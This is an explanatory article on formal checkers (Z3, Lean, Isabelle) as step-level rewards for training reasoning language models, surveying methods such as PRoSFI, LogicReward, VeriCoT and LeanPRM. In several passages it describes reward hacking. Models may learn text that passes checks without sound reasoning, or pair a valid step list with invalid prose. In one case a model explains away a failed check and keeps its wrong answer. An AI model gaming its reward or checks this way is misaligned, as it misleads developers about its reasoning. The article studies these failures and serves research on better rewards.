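# Formal verification as a reward signal for reasoning models, and the risk of rewarding form over logic

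## Reinforcement learning, final-answer rewards and formal checkers

Formal verification can serve as a reward signal for training reasoning models, which are large language models that write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Developers improve these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. On mathematics and logic problems, the reward usually depends only on whether the final answer matches a reference answer and whether the output has the required layout. A right answer reached by invalid steps therefore gets the same reward as one reached by valid steps. Since 2025, several research groups have also included in the reward the results of checking individual steps with a solver or a proof assistant, which applies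 fixed rules of logic. They hope this will teach models to reason validly, but models may instead learn to write text that passes the checks without reasoning any better than before.

### Scoring responses against each other

The usual training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model in training). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a form of an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, that needs fewer computing resources. The older algorithm trains a second network to predict how well a response will score, then compares the actual score with that prediction. GRPO omits the second network and compares each response's score with the average for several responses the model writes to the same problem.

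One round of training starts with a problem $q$, to which the model writes $G$ responses, $o_1, \dots, o_G$. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per problem; later projects often make do with 8 or 16. A reward function then gives each response $o_i$ a number $r_i$, and the method turns these numbers into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

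Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, "mean" is the average of the group's $G$ rewards, and "std" is their standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The advantage of response $i$, written $A_i$, is positive when the response scored above the group's average. Training makes a response's tokens (words or pieces of words) more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

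Suppose the model writes eight responses, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of the eight are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six of the eight are right, each right response gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. A right answer to a problem the model usually fails therefore counts three times as much as a right answer to one it usually solves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) questions this weighting, pointing out that dividing by the standard deviation favours problems on which the answers vary little in correctness.

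The advantages then enter an objective that training tries to increase, on average over the group:

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability that the updated model gives to response $o_i$, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it generated the response. "Clip" limits this ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that the developers choose. Once a good response has become more likely by that margin, raising its probability further does not increase the objective, which limits how far one lucky group can move the model. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The reward enters this expression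 only through $A_i$, so the model can learn about reasoning only from the differences between rewards within a group.

When all eight responses earn the same reward, the numerators and the standard deviation are all zero. *OR Else* (2026) explains that a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, but the group still contributes nothing to the comparison. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant that discards such groups and keeps only those with at least one right and one wrong answer. Under a final-answer reward, the model therefore learns nothing from eight right answers to one problem, even if three of the derivations are sound and five are nonsense. A reward that also depends on the steps would distinguish the sound derivations from the others.

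### The reward that DeepSeek-R1-Zero made standard

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes among other things a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it by GRPO directly from a base model, without first showing it human-written examples of reasoning. The reward was a plain sum, with equal weight on both parts:

$$\text{Reward} = \text{Reward}_{\text{accuracy}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}$$

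For mathematics problems, the accuracy part of the reward depended on whether the final answer, which the model had to put in a fixed place such as a box, matched the reference answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The format part gave points for enclosing the reasoning between prescribed opening and closing markers, regardless of what the model wrote between them. DeepSeek deliberately left the content of the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

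This simple reward was easy to copy. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, mention a series of follow-up projects and build their own as a baseline for logic problems. It gives 1.0 for a right answer in the right format, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for a wrong format. *Reasoning Curriculum* instead rewards only correctness, on the ground that a format reward can hinder exploration.

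All these versions reward outcomes. *DeepSeekMath* explains that, as a result, every token in a response receives the same advantage. Training therefore makes a false step more likely if the response still reaches the right answer, and a sound step less likely if the response later goes wrong.

The alternative is to give a reward at the end of each step, which *DeepSeekMath* calls process supervision. The method normalizes these rewards across the whole group, then gives each token the sum of the normalized rewards for all steps that end at or after it. A token in step three is therefore rewarded for step three and all later steps, but not for steps one and two. In a trial with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, small for its time, rewarding steps worked better than rewarding only the outcome on two benchmarks.

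Reliable step rewards are hard to obtain. Human labels are expensive and often wrong. *DeepSeekMath* puts the share of wrong annotations at about 20% even in PRM800K, a well-known dataset of mathematical solutions carefully labelled by trained annotators. *DeepSeekMath* itself took its step rewards from a process reward model, a neural network that estimates how good a step is. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used no neural reward models on reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are prone to reward hacking, in which the model in training finds outputs that score well without doing what the developers intended. The later journal version by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, adds that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on.

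So developers could choose between a rule-based reward that was hard to fool but ignored the reasoning and a learned reward that covered the reasoning but was easier to fool. Formal checkers are appealing because they seem to offer rule-based rewards for reasoning steps.

### What an SMT solver and Lean do

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. The formulas can involve numbers and other objects for which the solver has built-in theories, as well as plain true-or-false statements. Z3, the solver used in most of this research, returns one of three results. "Sat" means that the formulas can all be true together, and Z3 can supply an example, called a model. "Unsat" means that no such example exists. "Unknown" means that the solver stopped without an answer, which can happen with statements about "all"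 objects or with difficult arithmetic.

Lean is a proof assistant whose users write statements and proofs in a formal language. A small trusted program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every inference in it obeys the rules. The kernel does not search for proofs. They can come from a person, a language model, or a tactic, which is a small search procedure that Lean runs to try to build one. Chen and colleagues note that light tactics can typically verify a step in the fairly simple logic problems they used, and that Z3 or Prover9, an older automatic theorem prover, can too.

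For reward design, the main difference between Z3 and Lean is what a failure means. If Z3 finds a case where the premises hold and the conclusion does not, that counterexample proves the step invalid. A step may still be valid when Lean rejects its proof, because the tactic may have been too weak or the language model may have written bad Lean code. A reward that treats every Lean failure as a reasoning error will therefore punish some valid steps. Both tools check formulas rather than English, so their verdicts apply to the English step only as far as the formulas mean the same thing.

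### Two steps worked by refutation

A conclusion is entailed by its premises when no situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false. This definition looks awkward to apply, since there are endlessly many situations. The standard way round it is refutation: add the negation of the conclusion to the premises and ask whether everything can be true together. If $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n$ are the premises and $c$ is the conclusion, the step is valid exactly when

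$$\varphi_1 \land \dots \land \varphi_n \land \neg c$$

is unsatisfiable, where $\land$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, use this test on every step: an SMT solver has to return "unsat" before a conclusion may support later ones.

Chen and colleagues give a problem about a woman named Hattie. Hattie has moral courage, and everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles. The step concludes that Hattie stands up for her principles. With the negated conclusion added, the solver receives

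1. $\text{Courage}(\text{Hattie})$
2. $\forall x\,(\text{Courage}(x) \rightarrow \text{StandsUp}(x))$
3. $\neg\,\text{StandsUp}(\text{Hattie})$

where $\forall x$ means "for every $x$" and the arrow means "if … then". Formula 2 holds for everyone, so it holds for Hattie: if she has courage, she stands up. Formula 1 grants the courage, so she stands up. Formula 3 denies it. The three cannot be true together, the solver returns "unsat", and the step is valid. In Lean the same step has a very short direct proof. If `h3` names the fact about Hattie and `h4` names the general rule, the proof is `h4 Hattie h3`: apply the rule to Hattie and to the fact that she has courage.

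The second example adapts a fallacy that Zhang and colleagues use as an illustration. Managers have access, Alex is not a manager, and the step concludes that Alex lacks access. The negation of "Alex lacks access" is "Alex has access", so the question is whether that can be true together with both premises. It can. Take a world that contains only Alex, who is not a manager and has access:

| Formula | Role | Value in this world |
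|---|---|---|
| $\forall x\,(\text{Manager}(x) \rightarrow \text{Access}(x))$ | premise | true, since nobody is a manager and the rule covers managers only |
| $\neg\,\text{Manager}(\text{Alex})$ | premise | true |
| $\text{Access}(\text{Alex})$ | negated conclusion | true |

The solver returns "sat", and this world is a countermodel because the premises hold in it and the conclusion fails. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, Alex has access as an engineer, a possibility that the faulty step leaves out. Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent.

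A final-answer reward would often miss this error. Suppose the question is whether Alex has access, and another premise, such as a suspension, means that Alex does not. A model that ignores the suspension and argues from "not a manager" gets the right answer and the full reward.

The conclusion of the Alex step does not follow from the two premises, but they do not contradict it either. They are consistent with the conclusion, and also with Alex having neither the job nor the access. The difference between "not entailed" and "shown to be false" matters when reading the statistics, and a solver needs a separate query to check for each.

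### How often steps fail in correct answers

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* that a formal check disproved 39.3% of the steps in reasoning chains that ended in a correct answer, and 52.4% in chains that ended in a wrong one. If these figures are roughly right, the final answer is a poor guide to the reasoning behind it, because many steps fail in both kinds of chain and the failure rates differ by only about 13 percentage points.

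Their accuracy depends on how the steps were translated into formulas, which the paper barely explains. Its text does not state which model wrote the chains, which problems they answered, how many steps the count covers or who translated them. It does describe the translation procedure for the training data. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, splits a chain into logical modules, writes a short Python script for each module that calls Z3 or the algebra library SymPy, and predicts what the script will print. The pipeline runs the script and compares its output with the prediction. If they differ, a second model assesses whether the difference matters, and the pipeline then rewrites the reasoning to fit the output or discards the example. About 60% of 9,162 chains matched perfectly on the first attempt.

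A perfect match means that the script printed what its author expected, but the script may still misstate the English step. Results also depend heavily on which model translates. When Cao and colleagues gave 103 reasoning traces to each of three models, Claude converted 68.9% perfectly, Qwen3-235B 63.1% and DeepSeek-V3.2 48.5%. They concede that ambiguous text, or text that relies heavily on common sense, can produce faulty translations and therefore wrong verdicts.

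One of their own failure cases shows how badly this can go. The problem was to find the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, which is 27 (8 + 9 + 10). The model answered 81, which is not a cube at all, and wrote a Z3 script to check itself. The script tested whether three times the cube of 27 equals the cube of some multiple of 3, an equation that plays no part in the argument, and printed "DISPROVED". The argument was indeed wrong, but the verdict had nothing to do with the mistake. (The model then explained the verdict away and kept its answer.)

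The script also has a subtler fault: it was written to print "PROVED" if Z3 returned "sat", which means only that the claim could be true. The Alex step would pass this test, because "Alex lacks access" is consistent with its premises. Another script in the same paper, about the elasticity of demand, correctly adds the negation of the claim and gets "unsat". Both scripts come from models after training, so they don't show which convention was used for the 39.3%, but they do show that "proved" and "disproved" were not used consistently across the project.

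The 39.3% figure therefore deserves little trust, because a translator that wrongly failed that share of sound steps would produce it even if the chains contained no bad reasoning. Translation errors are a weaker explanation for the gap between correct and incorrect chains, since they should affect both about equally, unless wrong answers cluster on harder problems and those problems are also harder to translate. A disproved step also doesn't always spoil an argument, since a model may try an idea and drop it when it fails. A count of failed steps cannot distinguish a model that has learned to exploit its reward from one that makes mistakes, so Cao and colleagues go too far when they read their numbers as evidence of "pervasive" reward hacking. The measurement supports the more modest claim that correct answers are accompanied by steps that fail the check often enough to be worth studying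 under better conditions.

### ProverQA and Knights and Knaves

Two collections of logic problems provide such conditions, and most of the experiments with step checks use one or both. ProverQA contains 1,500 problems, split equally among easy, medium and hard, with stories from a language model and logic from Prover9. Each problem has premises in both English and formal notation, including some irrelevant ones as distractions, and a target statement to classify as true, false or uncertain. Chen and colleagues removed the "uncertain" cases before training.

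Knights and Knaves puzzles are set on an island where knights make only true statements, knaves make only false ones, and everyone is one or the other. A program generates the puzzles, each with two to eight islanders and exactly one solution, and the solver must work out who is which from what the islanders say. For example, if Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave, then Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

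A right answer is stronger evidence in Knights and Knaves than in ProverQA because it is harder to guess. With "uncertain" removed, a ProverQA problem has two possible answers, so guessing is right half the time. A Knights and Knaves puzzle with eight islanders has 256 possible answers, only one of which is correct. Both collections largely avoid the translation problem that complicates the figures of Cao and colleagues, at least for the premises. ProverQA supplies its premises as formulas, and a Knights and Knaves remark becomes a formula by a fixed pattern: the speaker is a knight if and only if the remark is true. The model still has to write its own conclusions in a form that a checker can read.

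## Writing reasoning in a form a checker can read

Z3 and Lean read only formulas, so a model's prose has to be translated before they can grade it. The names inside a formula don't affect how either program grades it, so replacing `Courage` with `P17` throughout the Hattie example leaves the verdict the same. Researchers have used both the model in training and separate translators to do the translation. They have also used formal checks to train a grader that reads ordinary prose.

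### Complete proofs in Lean

The most direct approach is to have the model in training write a complete Lean proof after its reasoning. Lean then checks the whole proof, and no other program has to fill in gaps. Chen and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and it largely failed. With prompting alone, few scripts compiled, whichever prompt they used, and a sister model specialized in code did no better. They then trained the model with GRPO, giving the full reward only for a right answer with verified steps. The model received that reward on only 13.77% of hard ProverQA problems and 4.35% of an extra-hard set they had generated with the same tools.

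The proofs that compiled usually relied on a single call to `simp`, a tactic that automatically simplifies a goal using known facts. Such a proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't check the steps the model wrote in English, so Lean would accept it even if those steps were nonsense.

Chen and colleagues write that this training lowered both accuracy and soundness compared with a final-answer reward. Their results table supports this only for the extra-hard set. On the hard problems, 33% of responses had a right answer and reasoning that another language model judged valid, compared with 22% under the final-answer reward. On the extra-hard problems, the figures were 10% and 12%. Writing Lean may therefore have helped somewhat on familiar problems, even though it produced few verified proofs.

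The low success rate itself hinders training, because a model's eight responses to a problem seldom include a complete proof for GRPO to reinforce. The low rate may well be a limitation of small models, since most progress in writing formal proofs has come from much larger ones.

### A step list that a prover completes

Chen and colleagues' solution is to ask less of the model. It reasons in prose and then writes a structured step list in JSON, a common text format for data. The list contains formulas but no proofs, which an automatic prover has to find. They call the method Process Reward over Structured Formal Intermediates, or PRoSFI. Each entry in the list has four fields:

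- `id`, a name by which later steps can cite this one
- `dependencies`, the names of the premises and earlier steps that it uses
- `conclusion`, one new formula in Lean's notation
- `rule`, the inference rule that the model says it is applying

The premises come with names and formulas already attached. In the full version of the Hattie problem, `h1` states that if Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect. `h2` states the same about a woman named Candy and is a distraction. `h3` (Hattie has moral courage) and `h4` (the rule about everyone who has it) are the premises from the earlier example. The question is whether it is true that Hattie does *not* gain community respect. The two possible answers also have names and formulas, `h_goal_true` and `h_goal_false`. With the names inside the formulas shortened, the trained model's list looks like this:

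```json
[
  {"id": "s1",
   "dependencies": ["h3", "h4"],
   "conclusion": "StandsUp Hattie",
   "rule": "Universal Instantiation + Modus Ponens"},
  {"id": "h_goal_false",
   "dependencies": ["h1", "s1"],
   "conclusion": "¬(¬Respect Hattie)",
   "rule": "Modus Ponens"}
]
```

Universal instantiation applies a rule about everyone to one person, and modus ponens derives "B" from "if A then B" and "A". For the first entry, a program looks up the formulas behind `h3` and `h4`, makes `StandsUp Hattie` the goal, and passes this problem to Lean, Z3 or Prover9. It then does the same for the second entry, with `h1` and the conclusion of `s1` as premises. The last entry's `id` is the model's answer. The checks run after the model has finished writing, so the prover does not delay generation.

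Each step must have fewer than five dependencies, a limit that developers can adjust. Without this limit, a model could write a single step that cites every premise and gives the answer. These problems are simple enough that a prover might well find the missing proof, and the reward would then measure the prover's reasoning instead of the model's.

The model cites premises by name, so it cannot misquote them, but it can still mislabel an inference. The second entry above cites modus ponens, which yields only "Hattie gains respect", and the double negation takes one more inference. The prover accepts the step anyway because the formula does follow. A more serious weakness is that the list and the prose are separate texts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas may not cover the whole argument, so a model can earn the full reward for a sound list that comes after unsound prose.

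### LogicReward: translating free prose

PRoSFI needs premises that are already in formal notation, and most questions have none. In *LogicReward*, Xu, Fei and colleagues (2025) leave the reasoning as prose and use a language model to translate it. They took about 6,000 problems from eight collections, including ProverQA, school science questions, and pairs of ordinary sentences where the task is to decide whether one follows from the other. For each problem they gathered eight responses, five from Qwen3-8B and three from GPT-4o, written as numbered steps with an answer at the end. Each step states its premises and the inference drawn from them.

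Part of a step's score depends on whether its premises appear in the problem. A program converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and matches each of the step's premises to the given premise with the most similar embedding. The step's premise score is the average of these similarities. This test is loose, because two sentences that differ only by the word "not" can have very similar embeddings. A step can also lose points for building on an earlier conclusion, because the formula compares its premises only with those in the original problem.

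The rest of the score depends on Isabelle, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. A language model first adds assumptions that the step leaves unstated, a process Xu and colleagues call soft unification. For example, Isabelle treats `Dad` and `Father` as unrelated symbols, so a step from one to the other fails unless a formula connects them. The language model then rewrites the step as a description of events and their participants, and translates that into Isabelle's language. Soft unification raised both the share of translations with correct syntax and the share of steps that Isabelle could prove.

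Adding assumptions can also let bad steps pass. For example, it is faulty to argue that Alex lacks access because Alex is not a manager, but the argument becomes valid if the language model adds the assumption that anyone who is not a manager lacks access. Isabelle checks what follows from the assumptions but cannot check whether they are true, so the method relies on the model to add only harmless ones.

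For two of the eight responses to each problem, Xu and colleagues also return Isabelle's error message to the language model when Isabelle rejects a step. The model then revises the step and its assumptions until Isabelle accepts it or the attempts run out. The researchers did this because, in a sample of 300 cases, they found real mistakes but also steps that looked valid and failed only for lack of background knowledge. The revisions raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.60, but it is unclear from that figure how much of the gain came from repaired translations and how much from assumptions that let a bad inference pass.

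For a response with $n$ steps, the final score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P_i + L_i}{2} \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\,O$$

where $P_i$ is the premise score of step $i$, $L_i$ is its logic score, and $O$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. (The paper's formula halves the total once more, which must be a slip, since the scores it reports run up to 1.) The logic score is 1 if Isabelle proves the step and 0 if the translation has correct syntax but the proof fails. If the syntax is wrong, the logic score is the average probability that the language model gave to the words of the inference, a measure of how confidently it wrote them.

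Suppose a response has a right answer and two steps. The first step has a premise score of 0.9 and Isabelle proves it, so it averages 0.95. The second has a premise score of 0.8 and Isabelle fails to prove it, so it averages 0.4. The response scores 0.84. If the second step's translation had instead contained a syntax error, and the model had written the step with an average probability of 0.9, the step would average 0.85 and the response would score 0.95. A translation that Isabelle can't parse therefore scores higher than one it can parse but fails to prove, even though the reward is meant to encourage checkable reasoning.

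A right answer alone is worth half a point, so no response with a wrong answer can outscore one with a right answer. Isabelle's verdicts mostly help rank responses whose answers are equally good.

Xu and colleagues used the scores to select training data rather than for reinforcement learning, where such slow checks would lengthen training. They first trained a model to imitate the highest-scoring response to each problem. They then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to the same problem and applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. Qwen3-8B's reported average accuracy on the test problems of the eight collections rose from 82.3% to 85.5%. Accuracy rose 26 points on FOLIO, a set of logic stories written by people, but fell almost 5 points on LogiQA, which draws on Chinese civil-service exams.

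To compare LogicReward with other ways of scoring responses, they trained another model, Llama-3.1-8B, four times on the same source problems. The averages they report do not match the plain means of the eight accuracies in the same table:

| How the training data were scored | Reported average (%) | Plain mean of the eight accuracies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LogicReward | 71.4 | 68.9 |
| Process reward model | 66.0 | 67.3 |
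| The model's own confidence | 64.3 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 60.2 | 62.4 |

Unequal test set sizes might explain some of the difference. By the plain means, LogicReward's lead over the process reward model shrinks from 5.4 points to about 1.5. The process reward model also does better on ProverQA and two other sets of artificial logic problems, where a formal checker should help most. Removing the Isabelle check from the score lowered the reported average by 8.9 points, which is evidence that the check itself helps. Removing the premise score lowered the average by 4.7 points.

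### Checking reasoning after it is finished: Safe and VeriCoT

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses translation into Lean to choose among finished solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4o writes a Lean theorem that would justify each step. For example, if a step turns one inequality into another, the old inequality becomes the premise and the new one the goal. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, then tries up to 16 times to prove the theorem. Each step ends in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved.

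The states are noisy. Of the steps that the prover proved, 56.7% came from solutions with a right answer, compared with 40.4% of those it failed to prove. Liu and colleagues therefore do not reject a solution over one unproved step. They use a very small neural network to turn the sequence of states into a score, then combine it with the score from a process reward model. Out of five solutions, they choose the one with the highest combined score.

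With Llama 3.1 writing the solutions, this method picked a right answer on 60.0% of problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The process reward model alone reached 58.1%, and combining it with another learned grader, without Lean, gave 59.6%. The advantage over combined learned graders was larger with a model from the DeepSeekMath project, at 52.4% against 50.1%. Lean seems to add a little information that learned graders lack, but checking a step with it takes roughly four to eight times as many calls to a language model as scoring the step with a process reward model. Liu and colleagues see this as an obstacle to using the method in reinforcement learning.

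*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) covers law and medicine as well as logic problems, so missing background knowledge matters more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translates each step into the input language of Z3. If the step neither follows from what the system has already accepted nor contradicts it, the language model proposes extra premises. These can come from the question, an attached document or common sense, and must be consistent with what has been accepted. A language model then judges whether each premise is acceptable, a safeguard that soft unification lacks.

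In their example, the question is whether a boy named Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The first step is that Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, Bob, both of which are given in the question. The second is that Charlie is at most 18. Nothing so far mentions ages, so the system adds a common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The third step is that children aged 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify, which follows from a document that gives the same rule for everyone under 21. The last step, that Charlie qualifies, needs no further premise.

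If the second step had put Charlie's age at 15 or less, the right label would have been "ungrounded", which VeriCoT uses for steps that it can find no adequate premises for. Feng and colleagues write that the system would have reported a contradiction, but the premises in the example don't produce one. "At most 18" allows Charlie to be 14, so the false step is unsupported but consistent with everything accepted so far. A contradiction would require another premise that sets a minimum age. VeriCoT uses a separate label, "untranslatable", for steps that it cannot turn into formulas.

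A chain of reasoning passes only if every step does, and most fail:

| Problems | Chains that pass (%) | Chains that pass without added premises (%) | Right answers among passing chains (%) | Right answers among all chains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial logic problems) | 45.2 | 3.3 | 94.1 | 75.8 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3 | 2.9 | 84.3 | 81.4 |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2 | 0.6 | 87.0 | 80.0 |

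Nearly all passes depend on premises that a language model supplied. A pass is good evidence that the answer is right on the logic problems, but on the biomedical questions it raises the chance of a right answer by only 3 percentage points. Feng and colleagues also used the verdicts to select data for fine-tuning and DPO, and report that the pass rate of the model's reasoning chains rose by 18% in relative terms. Because they used the same checker to select the data and measure the improvement, the model may have partly learned to write in a style that VeriCoT can translate.

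### LeanPRM: training a grader on Lean's verdicts

Long mathematical proofs are even harder to translate after they are written. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using Lean only to label training data. It then trains a grader on the English text, and the grader never receives a formula from the Lean proof. The grader is a process reward model like those that DeepSeek avoided for fear of reward hacking, except that its labels come from a formal checker instead of people.

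They started from about 17,800 theorem statements. For each one, a Claude model wrote a proof in a single pass, pairing every English step with the Lean step that carries it out. The model received no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes stayed in the proofs, where the grader could learn from them. Steps before the first Lean failure were labeled "correct", and the failing step and all later ones were labeled "incorrect". When Lean rejected a proof, a second language model call was used to classify the fault, based on the error message, as either in the mathematics or only in the Lean code. That call could also repair a syntax error once.

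One proof that needed this sorting had to show that if $d$ divides $n$, then $2^d - 1$ divides $2^n - 1$. Its third step correctly used the fact that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$, but Lean rejected the step because the Lean line cited the library's version of this fact in a form that the installed library did not accept.

Claude Opus 5 audited 99 proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 that the procedure had marked correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 marked incorrect. A second audit examined the failing steps by type of error. Where the second model call had attributed the failure to the Lean code, Opus judged between 77% and 93% of the steps sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed all proofs with such failures, but kept those where the call had attributed the failure to the mathematics. For each of the two most common mathematical errors, Opus still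 judged 13 of 30 steps sound. If Opus is right, the "correct" labels are very reliable, but a large share of the remaining "incorrect" labels are wrong.

The final collection has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps. The grader, based on Qwen3-4B, reads a theorem and its numbered English steps, reasons about them, and labels each step and the proof as a whole. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues train it by GRPO with the reward

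$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\,V$$

where $V$ is 1 if the verdict on the whole proof is right and 0 otherwise. For a proof that contains an error, $R_{\text{step}} = R_c \times R_i$: the share of correct steps that the grader labels correct, times the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a proof without errors, $R_{\text{step}}$ is 1 if the grader accepts every step and 0 otherwise.

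If the last two steps of a six-step proof are incorrect, a grader that flags only step 6 has $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 0.5$. Its verdict is right, so it scores $0.7 \times 1 \times 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65$. Multiplying $R_c$ by $R_i$ discourages giving every step the same label. A grader that labels every step correct has $R_i = 0$ and the wrong verdict, so it scores 0. A grader that labels every step incorrect has $R_c = 0$ and scores only the 0.3 for the right verdict.

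After training, the grader labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 held-out proofs, up from 48.2%. The same model trained on PRM800K's human labels reached 60.3%. The held-out proofs were produced the same way as the training data, so four outside benchmarks are better evidence. The LeanPRM grader scored 4 to 10 points higher than the PRM800K grader on three of them and 8 points lower on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K.

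The gains shrink when the grader chooses the best of 16 attempts at problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level. It picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, against 32.4% for a random choice. The experiments also do not isolate what Lean contributed, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train a grader on the same proofs with labels from a language model. Part of the advantage over PRM800K may therefore come from training on proofs. They suggest using the grader as a reward for training other models but have not tried it.

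### Does the formula mean what the sentence means?

Every formal check depends on faithfulness, the requirement that the formal text mean the same as the prose. Benchmarks such as ProverQA supply the premises as formulas, so the model doesn't have to translate them, but no solver tests whether the model's formal conclusions match its prose.

Even supplied formulas can differ from ordinary English. One ProverQA problem states that Brecken has experienced heartbreak and asks whether Brecken has never experienced it. An English speaker can answer from that statement alone, but in the formal version `has_experienced_heartbreak` and `has_never_experienced_heartbreak` are unrelated symbols, connected only by an additional premise that exactly one of them holds. A model that answers from the meaning of "never" reasons well in English, but its step fails the check if it does not cite that premise.

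Errors are common without supplied formulas. In the Safe project, GPT-4o wrote syntactically acceptable Lean for 30,809 of 43,652 steps. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, rated 80.9% of those statements as matching the English well and 18.6% as matching it poorly. Only about 57% of all steps therefore had a usable Lean statement that the judge considered faithful. The high proof rate doesn't show that the statements are faithful, because a prover can prove an irrelevant statement as easily as a relevant one.

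Human translators make many mistakes too. FOLIO, the main benchmark for this kind of translation, pairs each English sentence with a formula in first-order logic, the logic of statements about "all" and "some". In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked FOLIO's 275 validation examples by hand and found wrong formulas in 42.5%. About a quarter of these had syntax errors, which a program can catch. The others, 32% of all examples, were well-formed but had the wrong meaning. When Brunello and colleagues ran Z3 on the original formulas, its answer differed from the dataset's label 18% of the time, so a reward based on those formulas would contradict the answer key equally often.

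*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports similar mistakes in FOLIO's training problems. In one problem, a formula wrongly puts every professional with a high win ratio in the "Big 3", and this error may have led to a wrong label for the whole problem.

Language models score much higher at translation once the formulas are corrected. The accuracy of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, rose from 50.9% to 74.2%, so nearly half of its apparent errors disappeared. Some of the remaining errors occur because the English is ambiguous. Brunello and colleagues found that 17.8% of the examples allow more than one reasonable formula, but the scoring accepts only one. Gemma reached 82.7% on the unambiguous examples, though it was given the list of symbols to use.

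At that rate, if errors were independent, a five-sentence argument would be translated entirely correctly only about 39% of the time. Many reasoning steps are simpler than FOLIO's sentences, so the real figure may be higher. But a reward that requires every step to pass would often punish sound reasoning because of translation errors.

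## What is checked in a single step

Once a reasoning step is written as a formula, a program can test it in several ways, and researchers may call the step "verified" after any of them. The loosest test checks whether the step is well formed. Stricter tests check that it does not contradict the problem, that it follows from the problem as a whole, or that it follows from the few statements it cites. The strictest also require the step to apply the rule it names and to add something new. Two methods published in September 2026, Proof-R1 and SPRING, use different tests, so a step that earns full credit under one can fail under the other.

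### Proof-R1's four checks

PRoSFI, the method of Chen and colleagues, combines its step checks into one condition, that every step in the response passes. In Proof-R1, Zhang and colleagues record four verdicts for each step. As in PRoSFI, the model writes a structured list of steps, and the dataset supplies the premises as formulas.

- The schema check requires a unique identifier, a list of dependencies, one formal conclusion and a rule.
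- The entailment check is the refutation test, with only the statements that the step cites as premises.
- The rule check requires the inference to be an instance of the rule that the step names.
- The progress check rejects a conclusion that repeats an earlier one, restates a cited statement, or is a tautology (a formula that is true in every situation).

The progress check is necessary because empty steps pass the entailment check easily. A tautology follows from anything, and every statement follows from itself.

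The Hattie problem illustrates all four. `h3` is the premise that Hattie has moral courage, `h4` is the rule that people with courage stand up for their principles, and `h1` is the rule that respect follows if she does. The last column gives the number that Proof-R1 assigns to the step for training.

| Step | Check it fails | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Concludes `StandsUp Hattie` but has no rule field | schema | 0 |
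| From `h1` and `h3`, concludes `Respect Hattie` | entailment: neither statement establishes that she stands up for her principles | 0.1 |
| From `h3` and `h4`, concludes `StandsUp Hattie`, naming modus tollens (from "if A then B" and "not B", derive "not A") | rule | 0.3 |
| Repeats `StandsUp Hattie` later, with the right rule | progress | 0.3 |
| From `h3` and `h4`, concludes `StandsUp Hattie` for the first time, naming implication elimination | none | 1.0 |

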